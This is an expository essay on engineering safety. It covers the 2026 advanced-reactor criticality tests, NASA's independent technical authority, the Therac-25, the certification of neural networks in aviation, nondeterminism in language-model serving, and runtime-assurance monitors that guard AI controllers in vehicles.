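The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline* (2026) reports that the first two reactors reached criticality, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the third had met the president's goal. The American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* reports a fourth on July 4, and the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026) reports a fifth a month later.

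| Reactor | Company | Critical in 2026 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Groves | Oklo | 5 August | Lockhart, Texas |

The four reactors that met the deadline did so at "zero power", which in practice means very low power. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. At exactly one, the reaction continues at a steady rate and the reactor is critical. Reaching criticality doesn't show how much power a reactor can produce, because that steady rate can be a billion splits a second, which gives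 about 0.03 watts, or a billion times as many, which would heat a small town.

Most of the danger in a working reactor comes from heat and from the radioactive fragments of split nuclei, and both depend on how much energy the core has released. A test that runs at 100 watts for ten hours releases one kilowatt-hour and splits about 0.04 milligrams of uranium. A reactor with an electrical output of 10 megawatts, like the one Aalo plans, might produce 30 megawatts of heat. In a year at full power it would split about 11 kilograms of uranium, roughly 250 million times as much as the test. The test core needs no coolant to prevent damage, and it contains very little radioactive material that could drift over a nearby town.

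A zero-power reactor can still kill the people in the room. In October 1958, experimenters at Vinča, near Belgrade, were running one when its power began to climb. They had disconnected one of its three detectors because it behaved erratically. The other two had reached the top of their range, and the experimenters took the steady signal to mean steady power. Eventually one experimenter smelled ozone, which the radiation was making from the air. Six people received large doses of radiation, and one died.

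### What the tests proved

A zero-power test checks whether the physicists predicted the chain reaction correctly and whether the control system can start and stop it. It also requires a company to obtain fuel, build a core, train operators and pass a review. Nuclear News (2026) says that Antares's success validated its reactor physics, control systems and supply chain. It adds that Mark-0 has no equipment to remove heat or turn it into electricity, so the test could not have revealed faults in such equipment.

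Supporters of the programme accept this limit. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who write for the clean-energy group ClearPath, point out that a pile of bricks achieved zero-power criticality in 1942 and that the milestone comes many steps before reliable electricity. They value the programme because it lets companies find problems in a prototype before they risk a commercial plant. The Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* makes a similar case and admits that the date was partly chosen for effect. Josh Freed of Third Way, a think tank that wants far more nuclear power, dismissed the milestone as "just more noise".

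The tests also give very little evidence about the chance of an accident. If all five start-ups went perfectly, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of trouble was below about 45 per cent per start-up (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The rest of the confidence has to come from the rules and the reviews, so it matters who carried them out.

Isaiah Taylor, Valar's founder, said on the day Ward 250 went critical that the next goal was to produce power in it before 4 July, according to KSL's *Valar Atomics' nuclear reactor reaches criticality in Utah*. Kincer and Houghtalen credit the reactor only with criticality in their 16 July summary. Radiant aimed higher than the other entrants and planned to run its Kaleidos reactor at full power for 150 hours during the summer, as Exchange Monitor's *Advanced nuclear companies confident of meeting July 4 deadline* reported before the deadline.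 That run would test cooling, which the zero-power tests did not cover.

Valar's plans have grown faster than its test record. NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026) describes a proposal for some 456 reactors on federal land in Utah, totaling about 9.6 gigawatts, or 21 megawatts each. The first would start in 2028. A county commission has approved a campus of 40 to 120 reactors on adjacent state land, provided the NRC licenses them first, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Nuclear Startup Wins Local Approval For Up To 120 Small Reactors*.

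### Honest ways to be on time

A project can meet a date by attempting less. The executive order called for criticality and did not mention power, so companies could leave out the cooling system and still succeed. NASA dropped the early spacecraft and flew Apollo 8 without a lunar module. Leaving out the cooling system and the early spacecraft removed hazards as well as work, but leaving out the lunar module removed the crew's lifeboat. Managers need to check what a part protects before they drop it to save time.

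Lowering the hazard can also justify a shorter review. A core that holds a fraction of a milligram of radioactive fragments does not need the emergency planning of a power station, and a remote desert site reduces the number of people at risk. Nick Touran, a nuclear consultant, told Michigan Public that the worst accident is less severe in a smaller reactor. Lyman replied that even small reactors could put the public at greater risk if companies build them near towns without emergency plans.

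The lighter treatment becomes a problem if it continues once the hazard is no longer low. The rewritten *Facility Safety* order covers any advanced reactor that the Office of Nuclear Energy authorises, including one at full power. The NRC has agreed to create a faster path for designs that the department has tested, and told Michigan Public that it would "build on that work, not repeat it", provided the safety analysis was sound. Macfarlane thinks the NRC should use the department's findings but carry out its own analysis. She is right at least about cooling and containment, because a zero-power test produces no findings on either.

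Extra spending helps only if it goes to whatever is scarce. Antares alone had raised more than $140 million, according to Nuclear News, so it could afford people and parts, but reviewers were harder to find. About 30 experts were assessing the proposals in late 2025, the NRC lent a dozen staff, and the department emailed universities asking for volunteers. Apollo's managers had bought their test stands and trained their engineers years before the deadline, but a one-year programme had no time to train anyone.

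Finally, a sponsor can openly change a rule it considers too strict. The department did this badly when it dropped the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its order for the new reactors in August 2025, because the public could not read the result until the following February. The NRC handled the same change well. On 1 July 2026 it published a proposal to remove the phrase from its own regulations, which the public would have 45 days to comment on, according to Nuclear News (2026). Both agencies may be right that the phrase adds cost without much safety, but only the NRC gave critics a chance to show otherwise before the change took effect.

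A rule changed for one deadline may become the general rule. In August 2026 the Department of Energy replaced its *Facility Safety* order for all its sites. *Facility Safety* (2026) contains the same provision as the order for the test reactors, allowing an approval authority to accept alternatives to the listed standards.

### Someone who doesn't own the schedule

After the *Columbia* accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers who had their own budget from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only they could grant waivers from technical requirements, and they would decide what counted as an anomaly. If such a group had existed in 2002, it would have decided how to classify the lost foam, instead of the managers who wanted to launch.

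NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer. An early test came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against the next Shuttle launch because foam could still break off some small ramps on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. The Shuttle launched on 4 July and returned safely.

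The authority improved the decision, although it did not stop the launch. In 2006 the person who took the risk and the press both knew exactly what his experts thought, whereas in 2003 the engineers' doubts about foam had faded as they passed up the hierarchy. NASA flew the Shuttle 22 times after *Columbia* without losing another, but this is weak evidence for the reform, because even at the overall loss rate of 1 in 68 flights the chance of 22 successes in a row is about 72 per cent, and NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun to inspect the tiles in orbit.

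Apollo is a reason not to overstate the importance of independence. Low was responsible for the schedule and budget and also chaired the board that ruled on changes. He explained each decision in front of the people who disagreed with it, which may have partly substituted for an outside check. But the programme had just lost three men, and that memory restrained everyone in the room. A new programme that has not had an accident can't count on the same restraint.

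The Department of Energy had its own version of this protection. In 2004 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at the department's weapons sites, cited *Columbia* when it urged the department to strengthen central technical control. The department then created officials called Central Technical Authorities. The 2012 order requires their agreement for an exemption, but the order for the new reactors leaves them out.

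Hold points protect a project in another way. A hold point is a step in the plan where work stops until a named person confirms that it has met conditions set in advance. Reactor operators use them when they approach criticality for the first time:

1. They load part of the fuel, place a small neutron source in the core and count the neutrons that reach a detector.
2. They load more fuel and count again. As *k* approaches 1, the count grows without limit, so 1 divided by the count falls towards zero.
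3. They plot that fraction against the amount of fuel and extend the line to zero, which predicts where the core will become critical.
4. They add no more than about half of the remaining fuel, then stop and repeat the measurement.

Suppose the detector counts 100 neutrons a second with 10 fuel elements and 200 with 20. The inverse of the count has halved, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero at 30 elements. The operators may add five more, half of the remaining ten, before they must stop again. Real curves bend, so they repeat the measurement. Everyone agreed on this rule before the first element went in, so nobody has to argue about when to stop.

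This hold works because it takes little time and depends on a measurement. Holds that depend on judgement are weaker. The booster manager, for example, could himself waive the launch constraint on the Shuttle's seals. The reactor programme also had stages, including a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis and a final design review, which 40 reviewers attended in Aalo's case. These stages gave engineers a place to raise problems. However, the office that decided whether a company could pass had also been told to deliver three reactors by July.

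The next important hold for these reactors comes between zero power and full power, when heat and radioactive fragments begin to build up. The department could publish beforehand the requirements a reactor must meet at that point, such as its core staying cool after the pumps stop, and require agreement from engineers outside the Office of Nuclear Energy. This would delay a developer by some weeks. It would be easier to arrange now, while no president has set a date for full power.

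## What the rules require of a system

Reactor operators can rely on adding half of the remaining fuel and then measuring again because a core behaves smoothly. Each fuel element raises the neutron count by about as much as operators would predict from earlier measurements. If a core could run away at the twelfth element after showing nothing unusual at the eleventh, stopping halfway would not protect anyone. The other design rules also depend on properties that steel, air and gravity usually have and other systems may lack.

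### Six properties

To fail safely, a system needs a known safe state and a limit on its energy or authority, so that a failure can do only so much harm. The compressed-air tank is in its safe state when empty. If it holds 20 cubic metres of air at 10 bar, it can release roughly 25 megajoules, as much as 6 kilograms of TNT, and designers can calculate this without knowing what might burst it. For a controller, the equivalent limit is on its authority, meaning what its commands can make the rest of the system do. Boeing roughly quadrupled the authority of MCAS when it extended the software to low speeds.

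In her Nautilus Institute essay, Leveson describes a Navy pilot who was ferrying missiles and, as part of a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software substituted a better-placed missile, which was live. Apparently nobody knew the software could do this. Every part worked as its designers intended. If the aircraft had carried only dummies, it could not have fired a live missile, whatever its software did.

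Redundancy depends on causes of failure that engineers can separate. Otherwise they cannot multiply failure rates or, more generally, analyse a system one part at a time. Leveson says such an analysis requires parts that operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions two at a time. Safety often does not meet these conditions, unlike weight, which engineers can find by weighing the pieces of a machine separately and adding the results.

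A safety margin depends on a load that someone can measure and on behaviour that changes smoothly as the load changes. A crane that lifts 150 kilonewtons in a test will almost certainly lift 100, because the smaller load strains the same steel in the same way, but less. However, a shaft that spins safely at 1,500 revolutions per minute may shake itself apart at 1,000 if that speed matches its natural frequency, so designers have to know where such exceptions are.

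All three rules also need evidence that stays valid, so the system in service must be the one that engineers tested, working in the conditions they tested. A tank corrodes slowly, and an inspector can measure its wall. Software has the advantage that every copy of a program is identical, while no two welds are. But an update can replace the tested program in a minute, and Ariane 5 flew an almost unchanged program in conditions that nobody had tested.

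### Deterministic systems can be unpredictable

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. Determinism is not one of the six properties, because some deterministic systems are very hard to predict and some random ones are very easy to predict.

Hospitals have long treated tumours with radiation from cobalt-60. Nobody can predict when a particular cobalt atom will decay. But about 42 trillion atoms decay every second in a gram of cobalt-60, and chance typically alters that number by less than one part in a million. The source weakens by about 1.1 per cent a month, so staff can calculate years ahead how long a treatment should last.

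Software can be much harder to predict. Suppose the controller of the compressed-air tank stores a pressure of 12 bar as a binary number with 16 digits, or bits. If a fault flips one of these bits, the program still follows its instructions exactly. If the last bit flips, the reading becomes 13 and the valve still opens. But if the first bit, which marks the sign, flips, the reading becomes −32,756 and the valve stays shut.

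In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) explained why this kind of jump makes software hard to trust. He had just resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned missile defence. He wrote that continuous functions describe traditional engineering products, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. Engineers who keep every part within its normal range can therefore use mathematics to rule out surprises.

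Early digital devices jumped from one state to another, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer circuits have vastly more, but they consist largely of small repeated units, and engineers can test one unit thoroughly. Software has a huge number of states and little repetition. Even a program that reads only two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

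Parnas saw two partial remedies: building programs from small, well-organised modules and replacing continuous mathematics with logic. He thought logic had progressed too slowly to handle even small systems. Researchers have since verified some small systems. In 2009 a team proved that seL4, a program of about 8,700 lines that manages a computer's memory and hardware, matched its specification. Most large programs still have no such proof, and a proof cannot show that the specification was right.

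He also said that "fail-soft" software, which keeps working in a reduced form after a failure, had succeeded when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, parts failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. These conditions are close to those that redundancy, margins and safe failure need, which suggests that the old rules can work for software when the surrounding system supplies the properties the software lacks.

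Random failures can be easier to manage than systematic ones. Khlaaf (2023) warns in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods developed for random hardware failures do not uncover the design mistakes that cause software and AI failures. Determinism is still useful because it helps engineers reproduce a failure, find its cause, and check that the repair works.

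### What the Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The great danger was that the strong beam could fire without the target in place. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

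*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that on the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation, while the computer only added convenience. AECL gave the Therac-25's software more responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. A single programmer had developed the software over several years, starting from an older machine's code.

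AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out any remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for that figure. The quality assurance manager later told users that the software had 2,700 hours of use behind it. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have given AECL 95 per cent confidence only that the software failed less often than about once every 900 hours.

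In 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The machine was still setting its magnets, so the software applied the correction to only part of the machine, and the dose was wrong.

The last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, involved a counter that went up by one each time the program repeated a routine during set-up. The program checked the position of the machine's parts only if the counter was not zero. The counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An engineer who had watched 255 correct passes would have had no warning that the next one would skip it.

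Both failures were deterministic if the exact moment of a keystroke counts as part of the input. No operator controls that moment to a fraction of a second, so the failures seemed random to the clinics.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients in Tyler, but its interlocks prevented injuries. Its safety record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, and no longer applied once AECL removed some of the interlocks. The software could then deliver a lethal beam. Because the same program now controlled and checked the beam, one mistake could make both functions fail.

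AECL tried to fix the causes one at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, modified it and told users the machine was safer. Yakima had its first overdose that December. Leveson and Turner warn that with complex software "there will always be another bug". According to them, the eventual repairs included an independent circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects a dangerous level of radiation. The circuit protects patients from many software errors nobody has found yet.

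### The case for simple mechanical safeguards

Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that engineers could test electromechanical systems almost exhaustively and remove design errors before use, leaving only random wear, which could be measured. She reports that manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and weapons still often replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups they keep.

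In her Nautilus Institute essay, Leveson recommends that nuclear command systems use as little software as possible where more trustworthy hardware can do the job, and no AI at all, because nobody can currently show that it is trustworthy enough. Her argument is strongest for preventing accidental detonation, where a barrier or a lock can block the energy. It is harder to apply to a warning system, because a spring that responds to pressure cannot judge whether a radar echo is a missile. She accepts that future command systems will have to use software in critical functions.

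She also cites the Space Shuttle's flight-control program as very good software, with extraordinarily few errors in flight. She credits NASA's close control, detailed requirements written before any code, and extensive reviews and realistic tests.

Leveson uses SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a model for decisions about safety. It accepts only verifiable observations, measurements and tests, not probabilities of future events, so it would have excluded AECL's figure of one in 100 billion. Leveson writes that the Navy lost no submarine in the programme in its first 54 years, after previously losing one every three years on average. Better submarines and training may explain part of the improvement.

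### A frozen network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through several layers. Developers train the network on examples, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers. In a frozen network the weights no longer change, so the network can be as deterministic as any other program.

However, determinism does not give engineers the evidence they are used to. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that aviation standards assume engineers can trace each requirement to its implementation. In an ordinary program for the compressed-air tank, an inspector could point to the line that opens the valve above 11 bar. In a neural network, the behaviour comes from thousands of weights acting together, so nobody can name the requirement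 that a single weight of 0.37 meets.

Structural coverage, the usual check on how thorough testing is, also stops working for neural networks. It measures the share of a program's code that the tests have run. If no test of the tank's program goes above 10 bar, the instruction to open the valve never runs, and the coverage report shows a gap. But every input to a neural network passes through all its neurons, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. A developer could test a runway-detection network on one picture taken in sunshine and get full coverage without testing it in fog.

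Parnas's objection about continuity is weaker here than one might expect. The usual operations in a network are continuous, so a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output. But the input change may have to be very small. If each of ten layers can triple the difference between two inputs, the whole network can multiply it by up to 59,049 (3 to the tenth power).

For a small network, engineers may be able to prove a tighter limit on how quickly the output can change, and use it in place of the smoothness of steel. Suppose a network uses a pressure reading to set how far a valve opens, and engineers prove that its output never changes by more than 2 percentage points per bar. If they test it every 0.5 bar, every untested pressure is within 0.25 bar of a tested one, so the output there can differ from the nearest test result by at most 0.5 percentage points.

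This method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Testing 1,000 values of each input takes a million tests for two inputs and 10³⁰ for ten, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion tests a second. A camera image has millions of inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, but proving that a network meets them is much easier when the network is small.

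Many networks also end with a decision, such as "runway" if the score is above 0.5 and "no runway" otherwise, so a change from 0.499 to 0.501 reverses the answer. The relief valve also has a sudden threshold, but it is a single pressure that anyone can read from the drawing. The network's boundary between "runway" and "no runway" divides millions of possible images, and nobody has mapped it.

Developers usually train a neural network on powerful computers, but an aircraft runs it on a smaller processor that may round numbers differently. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires developers to show that converting the network for that processor has not degraded it, and to reassess their evidence if the processor later changes.

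### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer, but on most public services it does not.

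*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

The variation comes mainly from other customers' requests. A common explanation had been that the many processors on a chip finish in a different order each time, but when the company repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical. To save time, a server processes requests in batches, and it divides up the additions differently when the batch size changes. A question might share its batch with two others at night and with sixty at noon. The server is deterministic if its input includes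 everyone's requests, but a customer can't control the other requests, just as a Therac-25 operator couldn't control the timing of a keystroke.

The differences are tiny and usually don't affect the output. But when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a model answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

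Batch-invariant computation solves this problem by fixing the order of additions for each request, regardless of batch size. With this method, all 1,000 answers were the same. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent in the first version and 34 per cent after engineers on another project improved it. The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need identical answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one request for deterministic output that cut the whole batch's speed by 56 per cent, and suggests that this may be why developers mostly use the method for debugging and verification.

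Newer methods slow the server less. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the server always runs calculations of a standard shape, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant computation. A company short of chips still has a reason to leave such methods off if they slow its service at all.

Batch invariance covers only part of a serving system. *Vosti* (2026) notes that the scheduler and the stored results of earlier work also determine what the model calculates, so determinism has to hold across all of them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies one such store, the prefix cache, which saves the server from processing the same opening text twice. The study sent every request alone, so no other customer could affect the result, and examined how answers diverged when the server reused stored work. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6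 points when only the serving software changed. A company that runs its safety tests on one serving system and its public service on another may therefore be testing a slightly different system from the one its customers use. New hardware or a new software version can also change the results.

Even if a model always gave the same answer to the same input, the harder problem of small changes to the input would remain. If a customer adds a comma, batch invariance doesn't guarantee that the new answer will be close to the old one. A wrong answer that appears 1,000 times out of 1,000 is no safer than one that appears intermittently, though it is easier to investigate.

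### When the model can act

An AI agent is a language model in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search or a payment, sees the result and chooses again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a small difference can grow in this loop. In the paper's example, a customer disputes a refund. In one run the agent asks a question, in another it checks the account first, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a person.

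Developers can make the random choice of tokens repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, as long as the model, its input and the arithmetic also stay the same. Web pages and databases can still change between runs, so Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording what each tool returned and replaying it. This helps developers explain a past failure, but the recordings won't cover the circumstances of the agent's next task.

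Failures tend to cluster on particular inputs, as the errors shared among models and programs show. This makes them harder to deal with than random failures. If an agent failed once in 1,000 tasks purely by chance, it could do each task three times and take a vote, but this helps less when the same input tends to cause the same failure.

Defining a load for an agent is also difficult. Researchers sometimes measure a task by how long a person would need to do it, but an agent may finish a two-hour task and fail a two-minute one. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no defined operating envelope, the set of conditions in which a system should work properly, and that this makes their safety intractable to evaluate. She recommends defining one for each application. That would make testing more manageable, although the range of possible behaviour would still be vast. With a vocabulary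 of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of only 20 tokens.

| Property | Relief valve | Conventional software | Small frozen network | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe state | Open, with the tank empty | Depends on the machine it controls | Depends on the machine it controls | Often unclear, since stopping can leave work half done |
| Limited energy or authority | Can only open or close one vent | Limited by the equipment connected to it | Usually produces one number or label | As wide as its tools and permissions |
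| Separable causes of failure | Good, with a different type of valve as backup | Limited, because separate teams make similar mistakes | Limited if the networks share training data | Weak, because different models share errors |
| Measurable load | Pressure in bar | Often, as the range and rate of inputs | Yes, if it has few inputs | No reliable unit |
| Smooth behaviour | Yes, apart from one known threshold | No | Continuous but sometimes steep; engineers can check it if there are few inputs | No, because one token can change the plan |
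| Tested system is the one in use | Yes, with inspections for wear | Yes, until an update or a new use | Yes, on the same processor and within the tested conditions | Hard to ensure, because the model, tools and websites can all change |
| Deterministic | Nearly | Usually, though timing can matter | Yes, if the arithmetic stays the same | Only with special serving software, and its surroundings still vary |

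Designers can improve some entries in the last column without changing the model. An agent that can only draft a refund for a clerk to approve has far less authority than one that can send money, and an unapproved draft is a reasonable safe state. Nobody yet knows how to make a language model's behaviour smooth enough for a safety margin, so the margin has to come from another part of the system that engineers can measure. In the repaired Therac-25, it came from the pulse circuit, which measured radiation, so engineers did not need to predict what the software would do.

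## AI components inside physical systems

The pulse circuit on the repaired Therac-25 protected patients from software that nobody could prove correct. Engineers can guard an AI controller in much the same way through runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over while the system can still recover. A designer can then put a neural network in a vehicle without showing that the network is always right, but the monitor needs accurate sensors and a safe fallback action. Aviation regulators and the agencies that advise power plants and factories mostly rely on a blunter rule, which keeps AI away from decisions that could kill people.

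### A monitor, a switch and a backup

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early form of runtime assurance called Simplex. It paired a complex controller that performed well with a simple one that engineers could verify. Suppose a delivery van works this way, with an AI controller that steers and sets the speed. The van repeats these steps several times a second:

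1. The AI controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as "continue at 15 metres per second".
2. The monitor predicts where the van will be at the next check, and how fast it will be going, if it follows the command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup, a short program that only brakes, could still stop the van from there without hitting anything.
4. If the backup could, a switch lets the command through.
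5. If it could not, the switch blocks the command and the backup brakes immediately.

The monitor has to predict collisions because a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. A van travelling at 15 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away cannot brake in time.

The safety argument covers one step at a time. Suppose the backup could stop the van now. The monitor allows a command only if the backup could still stop the van at the next check, so the same reasoning applies at that check and at each one after it. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI chose its command, so it holds even if the AI is badly trained or gives a different answer every time. The argument does depend on the prediction, the switch and the brakes, so engineers can reserve development at the highest assurance levels for those parts.

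American F-16 fighters use a very similar design, with a human pilot in place of the AI. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no room left to avoid the ground, perhaps after passing out in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

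### Acting at 30 metres

For the van, the monitor's calculation is short. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a deceleration a, the distance needed to stop is

vt + v² ÷ 2a

The van travels at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour. If switching to the backup takes half a second, the van covers 7.5 metres in that time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 22.5 metres (15² ÷ (2 × 5)). The monitor must therefore act at least 30 metres from an obstacle.

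Each assumption behind the 30 metres can be wrong, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Change | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 30 m |
| The monitor checks only five times a second | 33 m |
| The AI accelerates at 3 m/s² during the half-second switch | 35.1 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 52.5 m |
| The van travels twice as fast | 105 m |

The AI keeps control until the switch is complete, so a careful designer assumes it will do the worst thing possible in that half second. Wet roads are harder to deal with. If the monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, the van hits the obstacle at about 38 kilometres per hour. If the monitor is always set for a wet road, it brakes on dry days for anything within 52.5 metres, and a city street seldom has that much clear space. A sensor that measures grip would help, but it would make the monitor more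 complex.

The designer must also decide when the AI gets control back. If it regains control as soon as there are 30 metres of clear road, it may accelerate, trigger the backup again and send the van lurching down the street. Requiring a longer clear stretch, such as 45 metres, before returning control prevents this.

### Where runtime assurance fails

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. If the van's distance sensor reads 10 per cent too high, the monitor acts when the obstacle is actually 27.3 metres away, and the van hits it at about 19 kilometres per hour. A fixed error of that size is easy to allow for, but a sensor that does not detect the obstacle at all is much harder to allow for. If the AI and the monitor use the same camera, fog can stop both from detecting the obstacle, which is a common-cause failure. Radar would still work in the fog, although it has other weaknesses.

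In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 18 metres per second, so she was roughly 100 metres away, and by the formula above the car needed about 41 metres to stop. But the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

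Uber had also weakened the car's emergency braking. Its engineers wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so they programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to a sudden hazard. The car travelled another 18 metres in that second. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The remaining backup was the person in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone.

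An incomplete list of hazards is the hardest weakness to find by testing the monitor, because the monitor works exactly as specified. The F-16's system compares the flight path with a map of the ground, so it does not protect against collisions with other aircraft. The van's monitor measures the distance ahead and would not detect a lorry coming from the side. It could also stop the van on a railway crossing, where standing still is dangerous.

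The backup can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over as usual, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, and testing the manoeuvre on an empty road would have given a designer no reason to object to it.

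An aircraft in flight cannot use stopping as a backup. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works because the sky above is usually empty and the aircraft can nearly always perform the recovery manoeuvre. An AI controller that lands an airliner would need a backup system able to complete the landing or climb away, and verifying that backup could be almost as much work as verifying the controller.

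Needless takeovers tempt people to disable the monitor, as false stops do in a chemical plant. The designers of the F-16 system ranked their aims strictly: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid the ground. They made the system wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was awake would already have pulled up. Uber added a one-second delay for the same reason, but it used up time in which the car could have slowed down.

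### A network that suggests an altitude

Aviation regulators have begun with uses of machine learning in which a mistake does little damage. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, has developed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the company chose this function as a trial because the pilot makes every decision. A failure would have minor effects, so the function is at assurance level D.

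Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, a description of the training data and how Collins had collected it, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded this in an approved "issue paper", a document it uses to settle questions that the rules did not foresee. Although the network was only a small part of the software, the FAA did not relax its demands.

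The trial is useful, but it was an easy case because the older calculation presumably gives engineers a correct answer to compare with the network's. No formula gives the correct answer when a network has to recognise a runway in a photograph.

EASA, Europe's aviation safety regulator, started with general guidance instead of individual applications. In a March 2024 concept paper, it said that it would at first refuse machine learning in any item at level A or B, the levels for failures that could kill. For unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled examples, it would accept only level D. EASA explained that it had little operating experience with its guidance, and that methods did not yet exist for meeting some of the most difficult requirements, such as a provable limit on how much worse a network will do on data it has never seen.

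Another reason to stop at level C is that experience in service could show fairly soon whether a level C network was as reliable as its developers believed. The level C limit is one failure in 100,000 flight hours, and about 300,000 hours without a failure would support that with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could log those hours in one year, but they would need a century for level B and 10,000 years for level A. Regulators do not demand such a trial at any of these levels.

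Another EASA limit affects runtime assurance. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes develop a part less rigorously because an independent part would catch its mistakes. EASA does not allow this inside an AI/ML constituent, its term for the network together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A manufacturer therefore cannot add a small checking program to that package and then develop the network less rigorously.

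The wording is unclear about monitors outside the package, like the one on the van. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the rule broadly, to mean that a network gets no credit merely for being part of a larger system. They also list runtime monitors among the methods people are exploring as possible evidence for approval. EASA's caution is reasonable for a checker that shares the network's inputs, since a bad input could cause both to fail. It is harder to justify for a separate monitor with its own sensor, which would work the same way whatever the network did.

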